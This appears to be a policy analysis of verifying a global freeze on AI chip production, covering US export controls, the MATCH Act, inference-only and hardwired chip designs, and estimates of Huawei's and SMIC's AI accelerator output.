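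The first reports suggest that the rule affects many chips unrelated to AI. TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese and other designers, and an unnamed source said the rule covered phone processors and chips for self-driving cars (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車* relayed a report that TSMC had told affected Chinese customers to suspend orders at 16 nm and below unless they had an American licence. Some could use only the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC has not confirmed these details.

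### Adapting the rule to a freeze

The American rule would need a major change before it could enforce a global freeze, because it exempts trusted designers, including the companies behind most of the world's AI accelerators. A freeze would have to apply to Nvidia and Google as strictly as to Sophgo. But without the exemption, a limit of 30 billion transistors would also catch Apple's larger laptop processors, which are legitimate products with more transistors than an H100.

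A list of permitted designs would probably work better than any numerical threshold. A fab needs a separate set of masks for each design, so inspectors could enforce the list by controlling which masks enter the plant. They could also take random dies from the line and have a laboratory compare them with the approved design, much as TechInsights examined Huawei's processor. Engineers from several countries would review each new design before production, using the numerical limits to decide which designs to check most closely.

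This arrangement would require more access than foundries have now. Phone and server companies would have to show their designs to foreign inspectors, and some would object strongly. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the AD102, a die used in both gaming and AI products. Governments would have to ban such dies, limit how many the fab could make, or track each one after it left the fab.

### What would make a chip inference-only

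Designers could instead build inference-only chips by exploiting the differences between inference and training. During inference, a chip multiplies the input to each layer of a model by that layer's parameters and passes the result on. During training, the chip also works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, then changes the parameters slightly. The backward pass roughly triples the arithmetic for each piece of text.

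Training also needs more memory than inference. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, compared with 2 bytes for inference at 16 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes to run and 1,120 gigabytes to train, not counting temporary results. But limiting each chip's memory would not prevent training, because developers can spread a model over many chips.

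Restricting a chip to low-precision numbers is also unreliable, because AI models can be trained with them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training when they calculate how long 16 H100s would take to reach the limits they propose.

Restricting the links between chips looks more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow connection to the outside. Users' questions and the model's answers are text, so they fit through the slow connection. Ordinary distributed training would require each group to exchange a correction for every parameter after every step, which is far more data.

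Suppose a group of chips has an outside connection that carries one megabyte a second. Sending out 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at 4 bytes each, would use less than half of that capacity. But the corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, total about 140 gigabytes and would take 39 hours to send once. Sending them at every step of a 100,000-step training run would take more than 400 years.

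A determined violator could greatly reduce the time spent exchanging results by using existing methods that let groups train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With an exchange every 500 steps, the same run would need only 200 exchanges, taking about 320 days in total. Compressing each correction from 16 bits to 4 would cut that to about 80 days. These methods can make training less efficient, and the estimate assumes that each group sends its results only once per exchange. Still, the estimate suggests that a connection too slow for today's usual methods might not stop a government that had prepared for it. This is partly why the draft treaty would restrict research on distributed training.

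A group of 128 H100s working at half speed performs about 6.3 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit operations a second, so it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in six months without exchanging anything with other groups. Groups would have to be much smaller to make a banned run impractical, but still large enough to hold the models that people want to use.

A limit on link speed is harder to undo if it is built into the chip. An owner who leaves an agreement can soon replace slow cables with fast ones, but would need new chips if the die lacks the circuits for fast links.

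Even chips with slow links could contribute to reinforcement learning, an increasingly important kind of training. The model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the attempts is inference, so a large pool of inference chips could do it while a few hidden training chips adjusted the parameters. The violator would have to send new parameters to the pool from time to time. The slow connection would hinder this, but someone could carry them in on disks. Inspectors would therefore need to control changes to the model as well as traffic between the chips.

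The hardwired chips in the Berkeley group's plan would remove that possibility, because their parameters are built into the circuits and nobody can change those parameters after manufacture. A thousand such chips can serve more users than one, but connecting them does not make it possible to train new parameters on them. To train a different model, a violator would need other hardware that could store and change the model's parameters.

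Hardwired chips could still help train new models on other hardware by generating large amounts of text for them to learn from, although the new models would mostly acquire abilities that the approved model already had. A chip might also include some writable memory so that customers could adapt the model, and a violator could use that memory to add small sets of trained parameters. Inspectors should therefore limit how much writable memory the design contains. Apart from these concerns, a hardwired chip is one of the easiest to check at a foundry, because its approved parameters are in the masks and inspectors can compare them with a reference copy before the first wafer goes into production.

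## The record of export controls since 2018

The foundry rule is part of a wider American effort to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. No government has frozen chip production worldwide, so this effort is the closest thing to a test of closing the supply chain.

Under the export controls, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML lost some Chinese business but kept growing because they could sell to everyone else. No government has tried to make them accept the freeze that a pause would require. China never agreed to the controls and has worked hard to defeat them, whereas in a pause it would be a party to the agreement, with inspectors in its fabs. The controls are therefore good evidence of how fast allied governments can act together and how a determined country responds, but poor evidence of whether the United States would restrain its own companies.

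### From one machine to a whole industry

The oldest control on chipmaking machines has also been the most successful. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML was preparing to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, American officials shared an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed. The Dutch have barred sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. This control came before the first delivery, so China had no EUV machines to run or take apart, whereas most later controls covered things it had already bought in quantity.

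Washington next restricted individual companies. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified goods. In August 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. That December it added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list and adopted a presumption against licences for equipment needed only to make chips at 10 nm or below. Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the Huawei listing officially concerned breaches of American sanctions, whereas with SMIC the department treated China's access to advanced chips as a threat in itself.

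The October 2022 rules stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China. They also required licences to supply Chinese fabs that made logic chips at 16 nm or below, or comparably advanced memory. American citizens and companies needed licences to help those fabs. Within days, American suppliers stopped installing equipment and withdrew their workers. Companies that depend on a government's goodwill would probably comply with a freeze about as quickly.

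America's allies took longer to act. Japan required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023, and in June of that year the Netherlands issued a rule covering the best immersion DUV machines. Chinese companies used the delay to buy equipment, and their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's fabs had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as three years earlier. A freeze negotiated in public would also give buyers warning, and they would probably rush to order AI chips before it began.

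The American rules also had gaps. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia's H800, a chip the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time and claimed jurisdiction over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment. The foundry rule followed in January 2025.

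Policy on finished chips then changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to stay within the 2023 limits. The Trump administration required a licence for it in April 2025, which halted sales, but said in July that it would grant licences. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's roughly 2,400.

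A year later the H200 was still legal to sell case by case, but Nvidia said it had stopped selling it. The company earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None of these changes required a new law, and a president could just as easily relax a freeze that relied on the same licensing powers.

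### How American law reaches foreign factories

Export law normally applies to goods that leave a country, but the foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that may never enter the United States. A foreign-made product can fall under American control if it came directly from American technology or software, or from equipment that is itself the product of such technology. Each version of the rule adds a further condition, such as a particular buyer or type of product. A foreign manufacturer whose product meets both conditions needs a licence from Washington. Steinfeld counts eight versions, most of them written after 2018.

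Under the *de minimis* rule, American law also covers a foreign machine if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The EUV machine bound for China was below that threshold. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American integrated circuit, counting a circuit as American if American machines helped make it. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip. For example, a scanner that ASML builds in the Netherlands could fall under American law because it contains one controller chip made in Taiwan with an American etching tool.

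In practice, the department exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan because they could impose controls themselves, as Suri (2026) explains in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*. The exemption left allied companies freer than American ones to sell to Chinese fabs and especially to service the machines already there.

The rule works best on companies that need something from the United States, so it gives Washington more power over factories in allied countries than over those in China. ASML depends on light sources from San Diego, and Suri thinks it would find removing American technology from its machines extremely difficult. A Chinese toolmaker that already operates without American parts and customers has much less to lose by ignoring the rule.

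### Who could stop what

CSIS compares the export control powers of the main chip-producing governments. The United States has far broader powers than any of its allies, and China has copied several of the American ones.

| Government | Restricting types of goods | Restricting named buyers | Reaching goods made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Broad, including rules for China alone | Entity List | Foreign direct product rule |
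| Netherlands and Germany | National controls allowed for public security or human rights | Only through sanctions | No real equivalent |
| Japan | National controls under a 1949 trade law | Mainly buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction | No real equivalent |
| South Korea | Some national controls possible | Narrower than the US list | No real equivalent |
| Taiwan | National controls, some covering advanced chips for China as a whole | Narrower than the US list | No real equivalent |
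| China | Broad, including rules for one country | Entity List equivalent since 2024 | Yes |

The Dutch and Japanese governments can restrict goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, as their 2023 rules show. Another CSIS article, *New Momentum, Old Problems*, claims that they cannot. The article is more persuasive about the effort involved, since new controls in either country need a good deal of legislative work and hurt a national champion.

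The Wassenaar Arrangement would be too slow for a freeze. Adding an item can take up to three years, and Russia, as a member, can block it. The arrangement also forbids measures aimed at a single state, which has made it poorly suited to controls on China, but a freeze that applied to everybody would meet that rule.

These export controls are powers over trade, and none lets a government order a domestic fab to stop. This limit would matter little at first in Taiwan and South Korea. Korean memory has to reach the packaging plants in Taiwan, and finished accelerators have to leave Taiwan for data centres elsewhere, so refusing export licences would stop most deliveries. But TSMC could still stockpile processors.

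Export controls do not stop sales within a country, so each producing country would need a domestic law to enforce a freeze. Once Arizona has its own packaging plants, an accelerator could travel from there to a data centre in Texas without crossing a border. SMIC already makes processors in China for Chinese customers. Germany would also have trouble enforcing a freeze through export controls, because Zeiss sends its mirrors to a customer inside the European Union, where export licensing generally does not apply. Export controls could hold back deliveries for some months while parliaments passed these laws.

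### The MATCH Act

American toolmakers have complained for years that they are barred from selling and repairing machines in China that their foreign competitors may sell and repair there. The MATCH Act would force allies to close that gap. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, describes it as setting a deadline for the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

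The version before the House committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), would give American agencies 90 days to identify the "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. Diplomats would meanwhile ask allied governments to restrict sales and servicing. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that every ally had done so. If they could not, the Commerce Department would apply American controls directly to the allies' companies, including to machines with any American content, or cut off essential components. A single waiver could add 60 days, and the law would expire after five years.

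The Senate bill moves faster at first, allowing 150 days and an extension of up to 90 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). An ally could hold out for up to 300 days under the House text and 240 under the Senate's. The House text mentions the danger that China will use a delay to stockpile equipment.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism for tracking their location or inventory, and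 it comes closer to monitored production than any of the other measures. None of the three was law yet, and the final text had not been published.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the MATCH Act would backfire. He said in October that limiting immersion machines "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" the country from building its own, as The Vanguard USA reports in *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue, or roughly €9 billion, so Dassen has an obvious interest in opposing the bill. But some evidence supports his view. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The controls are probably only part of the reason, because Beijing also pushes its fabs to buy domestic equipment. Since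 December 2025 it has required them to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese companies.

Forecasts of the act's effect differ widely. Suri believes that a well-enforced ban on immersion machines would cripple China's ability to make leading-edge logic chips at scale, while the Hindustan Times article expects it to do little to slow China's push for self-sufficiency. A ban on new sales would leave the 340 machines in place, so its effect depends heavily on whether ASML can keep servicing them. Eastland reports that an earlier draft would have forbidden ASML to service restricted machines, but the act would now allow it with American permission. This could still amount to a ban if officials refused every application, as the Senate bill intended. A lithography expert quoted in the Hindustan Times article warns that if servicing were banned, a Chinese company would take over the machines,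 hire ASML's local staff and learn from both. That would be harder to hide under a freeze with inspectors present.

The Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the European Commission joined the protest. The Dutch trade minister objected that the United States "is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. Days later the foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that he aimed to stop the bill from passing. The Dutch were objecting to an American order to stop selling to one country, so their objections don't show how they would respond to a treaty they had helped to write. However, ASML would lose far more under a halt to all its sales than under the MATCH Act.

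Some American critics prefer negotiation. Amuse on X points out that in 2024, after the Dutch updated their own controls, licensing of two ASML immersion machines moved from Washington to The Hague without an act of Congress. The newsletter argues that the president should keep that freedom. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* also describes the transfer of authority from the executive to Congress as the act's biggest change. Less presidential discretion might be an advantage for a long pause, given how quickly policy on the H20 and H200 changed, though even this law would last only five years.

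### Rare earths and what they bought

China has responded to the controls by restricting exports of raw materials. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in Global Rift, a small newsletter. These metals go into the magnets of electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and ASML's machines. In December 2024, after the American rules on memory and equipment, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. In April 2025 it required licences to export seven rare earths. In October it added five more and claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese material, a step closely resembling the foreign direct product rule.

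Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October measures and the ban on the three metals for about a year. The United States suspended a new rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed Chinese companies. China thus stopped the latest expansion of the controls, but the chip rules of 2022 to 2024 and the Dutch ban on EUV sales stayed in place. Trump approved H200 sales a few weeks later, though it is unclear whether China's mineral restrictions contributed to that decision.

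China also kept much of its leverage. It still requires licences to export the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and it still bans sales to American military users of the metals covered by its 2024 order. In November 2026 Beijing renewed both suspensions for only two months, until 10 January for the rare earths and 27 January for the other materials. An analyst quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the new expiry dates roughly match the end of the tariff truce.

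Ordinary chips can serve the same purpose. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda plants in Mexico. In April 2026 Beijing combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one set of regulations on supply-chain security.

Such pressure would be a serious obstacle to a freeze imposed on China. It would hurt carmakers and the arms industry, which would press their governments to give way. Cutting off ASML's magnets would not help China much, since few new lithography machines would be needed during a freeze. A freeze that China had agreed to would largely avoid this problem, but Beijing could use the same threat to bargain over the terms or to discourage punishment if it were caught cheating.

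### Would governments choose a pause?

American politicians are willing to restrict chips as long as the restrictions target China. The three measures in the defence package have support from both parties, and none limits what American companies may build at home. Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown. But according to the Washington Free Beacon, his administration moved in the summer of 2026 from a hands-off policy to limiting the release of some models, because they can find and exploit software flaws. These limits restrict who may use a finished model, but developers may still train new ones.

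A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez comes much closer to a freeze. It would ban the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. The domestic ban would cover construction that export law does not reach. The export ban matters just as much, because without it American companies could build their data centres abroad. But the bill would bind only the United States. Chinese foundries would keep producing, and TSMC could look for other customers unless Washington used its foreign direct product rule against those customers.

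Beijing's actions offer little sign that it would accept limits on its own chips. In July it denounced the American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and it is paying heavily to replace foreign equipment. China has spent years escaping one set of chip controls and would need good reason to think a treaty was not another. American officials have made it harder to persuade by saying openly that they want to keep China behind. In 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of China's position in AI and chip design, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

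Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in December 2026 for the fourth time that year. But the US-Chinese truce over tariffs and minerals lasted one year, and its renewal lasted two months. A pause on AI would have to last far longer, with more at stake for both countries.

Critics doubt that any treaty could work. Besides arguing from nuclear history, the Washington Free Beacon says that negotiations come too late. Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites, and the article argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while under attack. Under a production freeze, defenders could keep running existing models on the chips they own, though attackers could too. The article's warning against unilateral disarmament is a stronger objection to the Sanders bill than to a freeze that China had joined.

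The nuclear record is also less discouraging than the article suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Treaties, security guarantees and the difficulty of making fissile material all contributed, though nobody can say exactly how much each did. But an AI agreement might need to do better. If a single violator could gain a decisive advantage from one successful training run, an agreement that held the number of violators to four would still fail.

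## Estimates of China's AI chip output

If China stayed out of a production freeze, it could keep making AI chips, because it has its own foundries, memory makers and packaging companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei's total output matters more than its size relative to Nvidia's, because such a freeze would stop Nvidia's production but not Huawei's.

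### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

Huawei has used up most of the dies it obtained from TSMC and now depends mainly on SMIC for its processors. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can mass-produce 7 nm logic chips, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026), and it has no EUV machines.

An immersion DUV machine can print a pattern that repeats about every 77 nm, with lines and gaps each just under 39 nm wide. In a 7 nm-class chip, the finest wires repeat about every 40 nm and the transistors' silicon fins about every 30 nm. SMIC therefore has to build each of these layers in several stages.

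The simplest method divides the lines between two masks. The fab prints every other line and etches it into a hard film on the wafer. It then applies fresh resist, prints the remaining lines in the gaps and etches those too. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished lines are twice as close together as the lines from either exposure alone.

For the finest layers, fabs use self-aligned patterning. The fab prints temporary lines, covers them with a thin film, and etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the lines. It then removes the lines, and the two thin walls of film left by each one serve as the mask for a pattern twice as fine. In quadruple patterning, the fab repeats the process using those walls as the temporary lines, which makes the pattern four times as fine, with a line about every 19 nm. The walls form closed loops, so the fab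 needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, uses quadruple patterning in its newest chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

A layer with three exposures occupies lithography machines three times as long as a layer with one, and each exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascend chips, while TSMC takes about three on similar nodes (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

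Alignment also gets harder. Suppose the wires and the gaps between them are both 20 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, one gap shrinks to 16 nm and the next grows to 24 nm. Current can leak between wires across a narrow gap, and a misplaced cut can sever the wrong wire. Extra steps also lower the yield, even when each one is reliable. If 100 added steps each ruined 0.3% of the dies, the fab would lose about a quarter of its dies.

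SMIC has nevertheless gone further with this method than many people expected. Its latest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, which is comparable to TSMC's N6 but only half the density of the 3 nm process Nvidia uses for its Rubin accelerators. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that N+3 packs its wires more tightly than Intel's most advanced process but doesn't match modern nodes in performance or efficiency. Epoch expects N+4, the next step, to be only about 20% denser, and thinks SMIC won't get below the 5 nm level before the end of the decade.

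Cost doesn't seem to be stopping SMIC from using repeated exposures. Its profit tripled in the second quarter of 2026 while it raised prices. An industry official told The Korea Herald that the economics of repeated exposures "simply don't work", which is probably true for a company that competes with TSMC, but SMIC's Chinese customers have few alternatives.

### SMIC's wafers and yields

The most detailed public estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity is in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). It puts capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative. SMIC reports a total capacity equivalent to 1.1 million 8-inch wafers a month, or roughly 490,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for advanced chips, so the 60,000 estimated for 2026 would be about an eighth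 of the total.

Huawei is also building its own fabs, which Patel and colleagues think could eventually produce more than SMIC. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. By 2027, an estimate that covers only SMIC may therefore be too low.

Yields are much less certain, because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes them. Epoch uses a standard formula, which assumes that defects fall evenly across the wafer:

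yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work. Each is 137 square millimetres, so the formula gives about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, for which the formula gives a yield of 18%. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, which would yield 35%. Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise the yield, as Epoch suggests. These yields are only illustrative, because they depend on the assumed 70%.

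### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The Ascend 950 can be used to estimate what SMIC could produce if no other input were scarce. In Patel and colleagues' baseline scenario, Ascend dies take up at most 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Each wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. Epoch assumes that 80% of older Ascend chips survive packaging and rates the 950 as equivalent to about half an H100.

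| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 240,000 wafers × 143 dies | 34 million dies |
| × 35% yield | 12 million working dies |
| ÷ 2 dies per chip | 6 million pairs |
| × 80% packaging yield | 4.8 million accelerators |
| × 0.5 | 2.4 million H100-equivalents |

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. SMIC could thus use well under half of its advanced capacity to make enough processors to match about a tenth of Nvidia's output.

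This is more than three times as many accelerators as Epoch expects Huawei to make, and the gap is too large to be explained by an error in the yield estimate. Epoch's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At 20,000 wafers a month, the supply of processors would limit Huawei to that number only if the yield fell to about 8%.

Other customers compete with Huawei for SMIC's 7nm wafers, though. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's limited capacity is a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, and phone processors use the same production lines (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*). Small designers may well lack wafers even while Huawei's shortage is in memory.

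### Why the estimates of Ascend output differ

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch estimates 800,000. Epoch takes some of its main inputs from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites Bloomberg's sources for a lower 2025 figure of about 300,000 for the 910C, with 600,000 planned for 2026.

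| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs | 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, without foreign memory | Wafer capacity, stockpiles and a forecast of CXMT's memory output |
| Bloomberg, relayed by IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 Ascends | 1.5 million Ascends | Memory from each known source, divided by the amount each chip needs |

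The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 accelerators with two dies each. The forecasts for 2026 also depend on which kinds of memory they include. Patel and colleagues considered only HBM made in China and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed a version of the Ascend 950 to use slower memory.

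That version, the 950PR, makes up half of Epoch's total. It handles the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's text, which takes a lot of computation but relatively little memory traffic. Epoch infers from the chip's bandwidth and a purported photograph that its memory is close to LPDDR, the type used in phones, but Tom's Hardware describes it as HBM. The rest of Epoch's total is 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 240,000 950DTs (the version with faster memory) with Chinese HBM, and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, which supports Epoch's total but not its breakdown by chip.

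SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Epoch allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator, so if production grows steadily, accelerators finished in 2027 would use three to four times as much Chinese HBM as those finished in 2026. As a rough estimate, Huawei could then make about 800,000 950DTs in 2027, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, if yields don't improve. Another 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to about 800,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than in 2026, when Huawei still had foreign memory to use up.

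Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027 (The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*), which may change the mix of AI chips China produces. The earlier launch is weak evidence of higher output because it doesn't increase the supply of memory.

### Memory runs out first

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement. Patel and colleagues calculate that the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Epoch expects it to run out in 2026.

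CXMT is the most likely replacement. It already makes about a tenth of the world's DRAM by revenue, but to make HBM it must also etch tiny vertical holes through each memory die, fill them with copper, grind the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, and stack eight or twelve dies. One bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer has an 85% chance of success, only 27% of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 70% if the chance is about 96%.

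CXMT seems to be near the lower figure. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips, an advanced type of HBM, are usable, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's, according to unnamed people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. They expected limited production to begin around the end of 2026. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation. Raising the success rate for each layer from 85% to 93% would roughly double CXMT's output of working eight-layer stacks.

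Epoch's estimate of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 looks optimistic. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. The smaller memory maker XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it produces anything. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei's output for the year would fall to about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

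The accelerator also needs advanced packaging. China is relatively strong here because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. CXMT is building its own HBM-stacking plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026.

Beijing's requests in trade talks are good evidence that memory was the tightest limit on China's AI chip output in 2025. It wanted Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but according to Patel and colleagues it didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. But memory may not remain the tightest limit. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects AI memory supply to roughly meet demand after mid-2028 while processors stay scarce (Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

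### Dependence on foreign machines

SMIC still needs imported lithography machines to print the finest layers of its advanced chips, though Chinese toolmakers supply some machines for less demanding lithography. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion machine that some SMIC plants may legally buy, can make 7 nm-class chips and probably finer ones if the owner accepts low output and yield.

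A ban on new scanners would have little effect on China's AI chip output for several years, because making the chips takes so few scanners. If an advanced wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and each machine makes 4,000 a day, SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month with 25 machines, and the 20,000 wafers in the worked example would need eight or nine. China has at least 340 DUV machines. Not all of them are precise enough for the finest layers, and the number of exposures is a guess. But even if the real requirement were several times higher, China could meet it by taking machines from other products.

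Withdrawing service would have more effect. Suri expects it to degrade China's machines over time, since they need frequent and complex maintenance. SMIC could protect its output of AI processors by making fewer phone chips, much as TSMC could. Losing parts for etching, deposition and inspection equipment could also hurt production, but many component makers are in countries without matching controls. Patel and colleagues cite VAT Group in Switzerland as an example.

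Memory production is more exposed to new equipment controls, because China is still building its HBM lines. American rules cover the machines that fill the vertical holes in stacked chips with copper, but not most of the equipment for bonding and inspecting the stacks. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of machines for bonding individual dies, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. If the Netherlands, Austria and Japan stopped selling bonding and inspection equipment to China, CXMT's expansion would probably slow sooner than SMIC's output of processors would fall. But CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can run older bonding machines more slowly.

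A freeze on HBM production in South Korea and the United States would have the quickest effect because it would end the supply of new foreign memory. By Epoch's figures, accelerators with foreign HBM provide over 40% of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Most of that memory comes from stockpiles that Huawei will soon use up anyway, so the freeze would mainly prevent China from replacing them through smuggling.

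Restrictions on scanners would matter more towards 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The worked example gives about 10 H100-equivalents per wafer, or 12 with N+4's extra density. At 12 per wafer, Huawei would need 1 to 1.5 million advanced wafers, more than SMIC's entire forecast capacity for 2027. China could not reach that level without many more fabs, and allies could ban sales of the machines those fabs would need.

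### What China could build during a pause

A freeze without China's consent would thus leave it able to add something like 800,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. Epoch estimates that China could add about a million in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone, and chips with slower memory would add to this. A million H100s working at half speed would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about half an hour.

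Huawei's chips could also support a frontier training run, at least on paper. Fithian estimated that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's average product in 2026, 100,000 of them would equal about 390,000 H100s. Huawei's output in a single year would exceed that.

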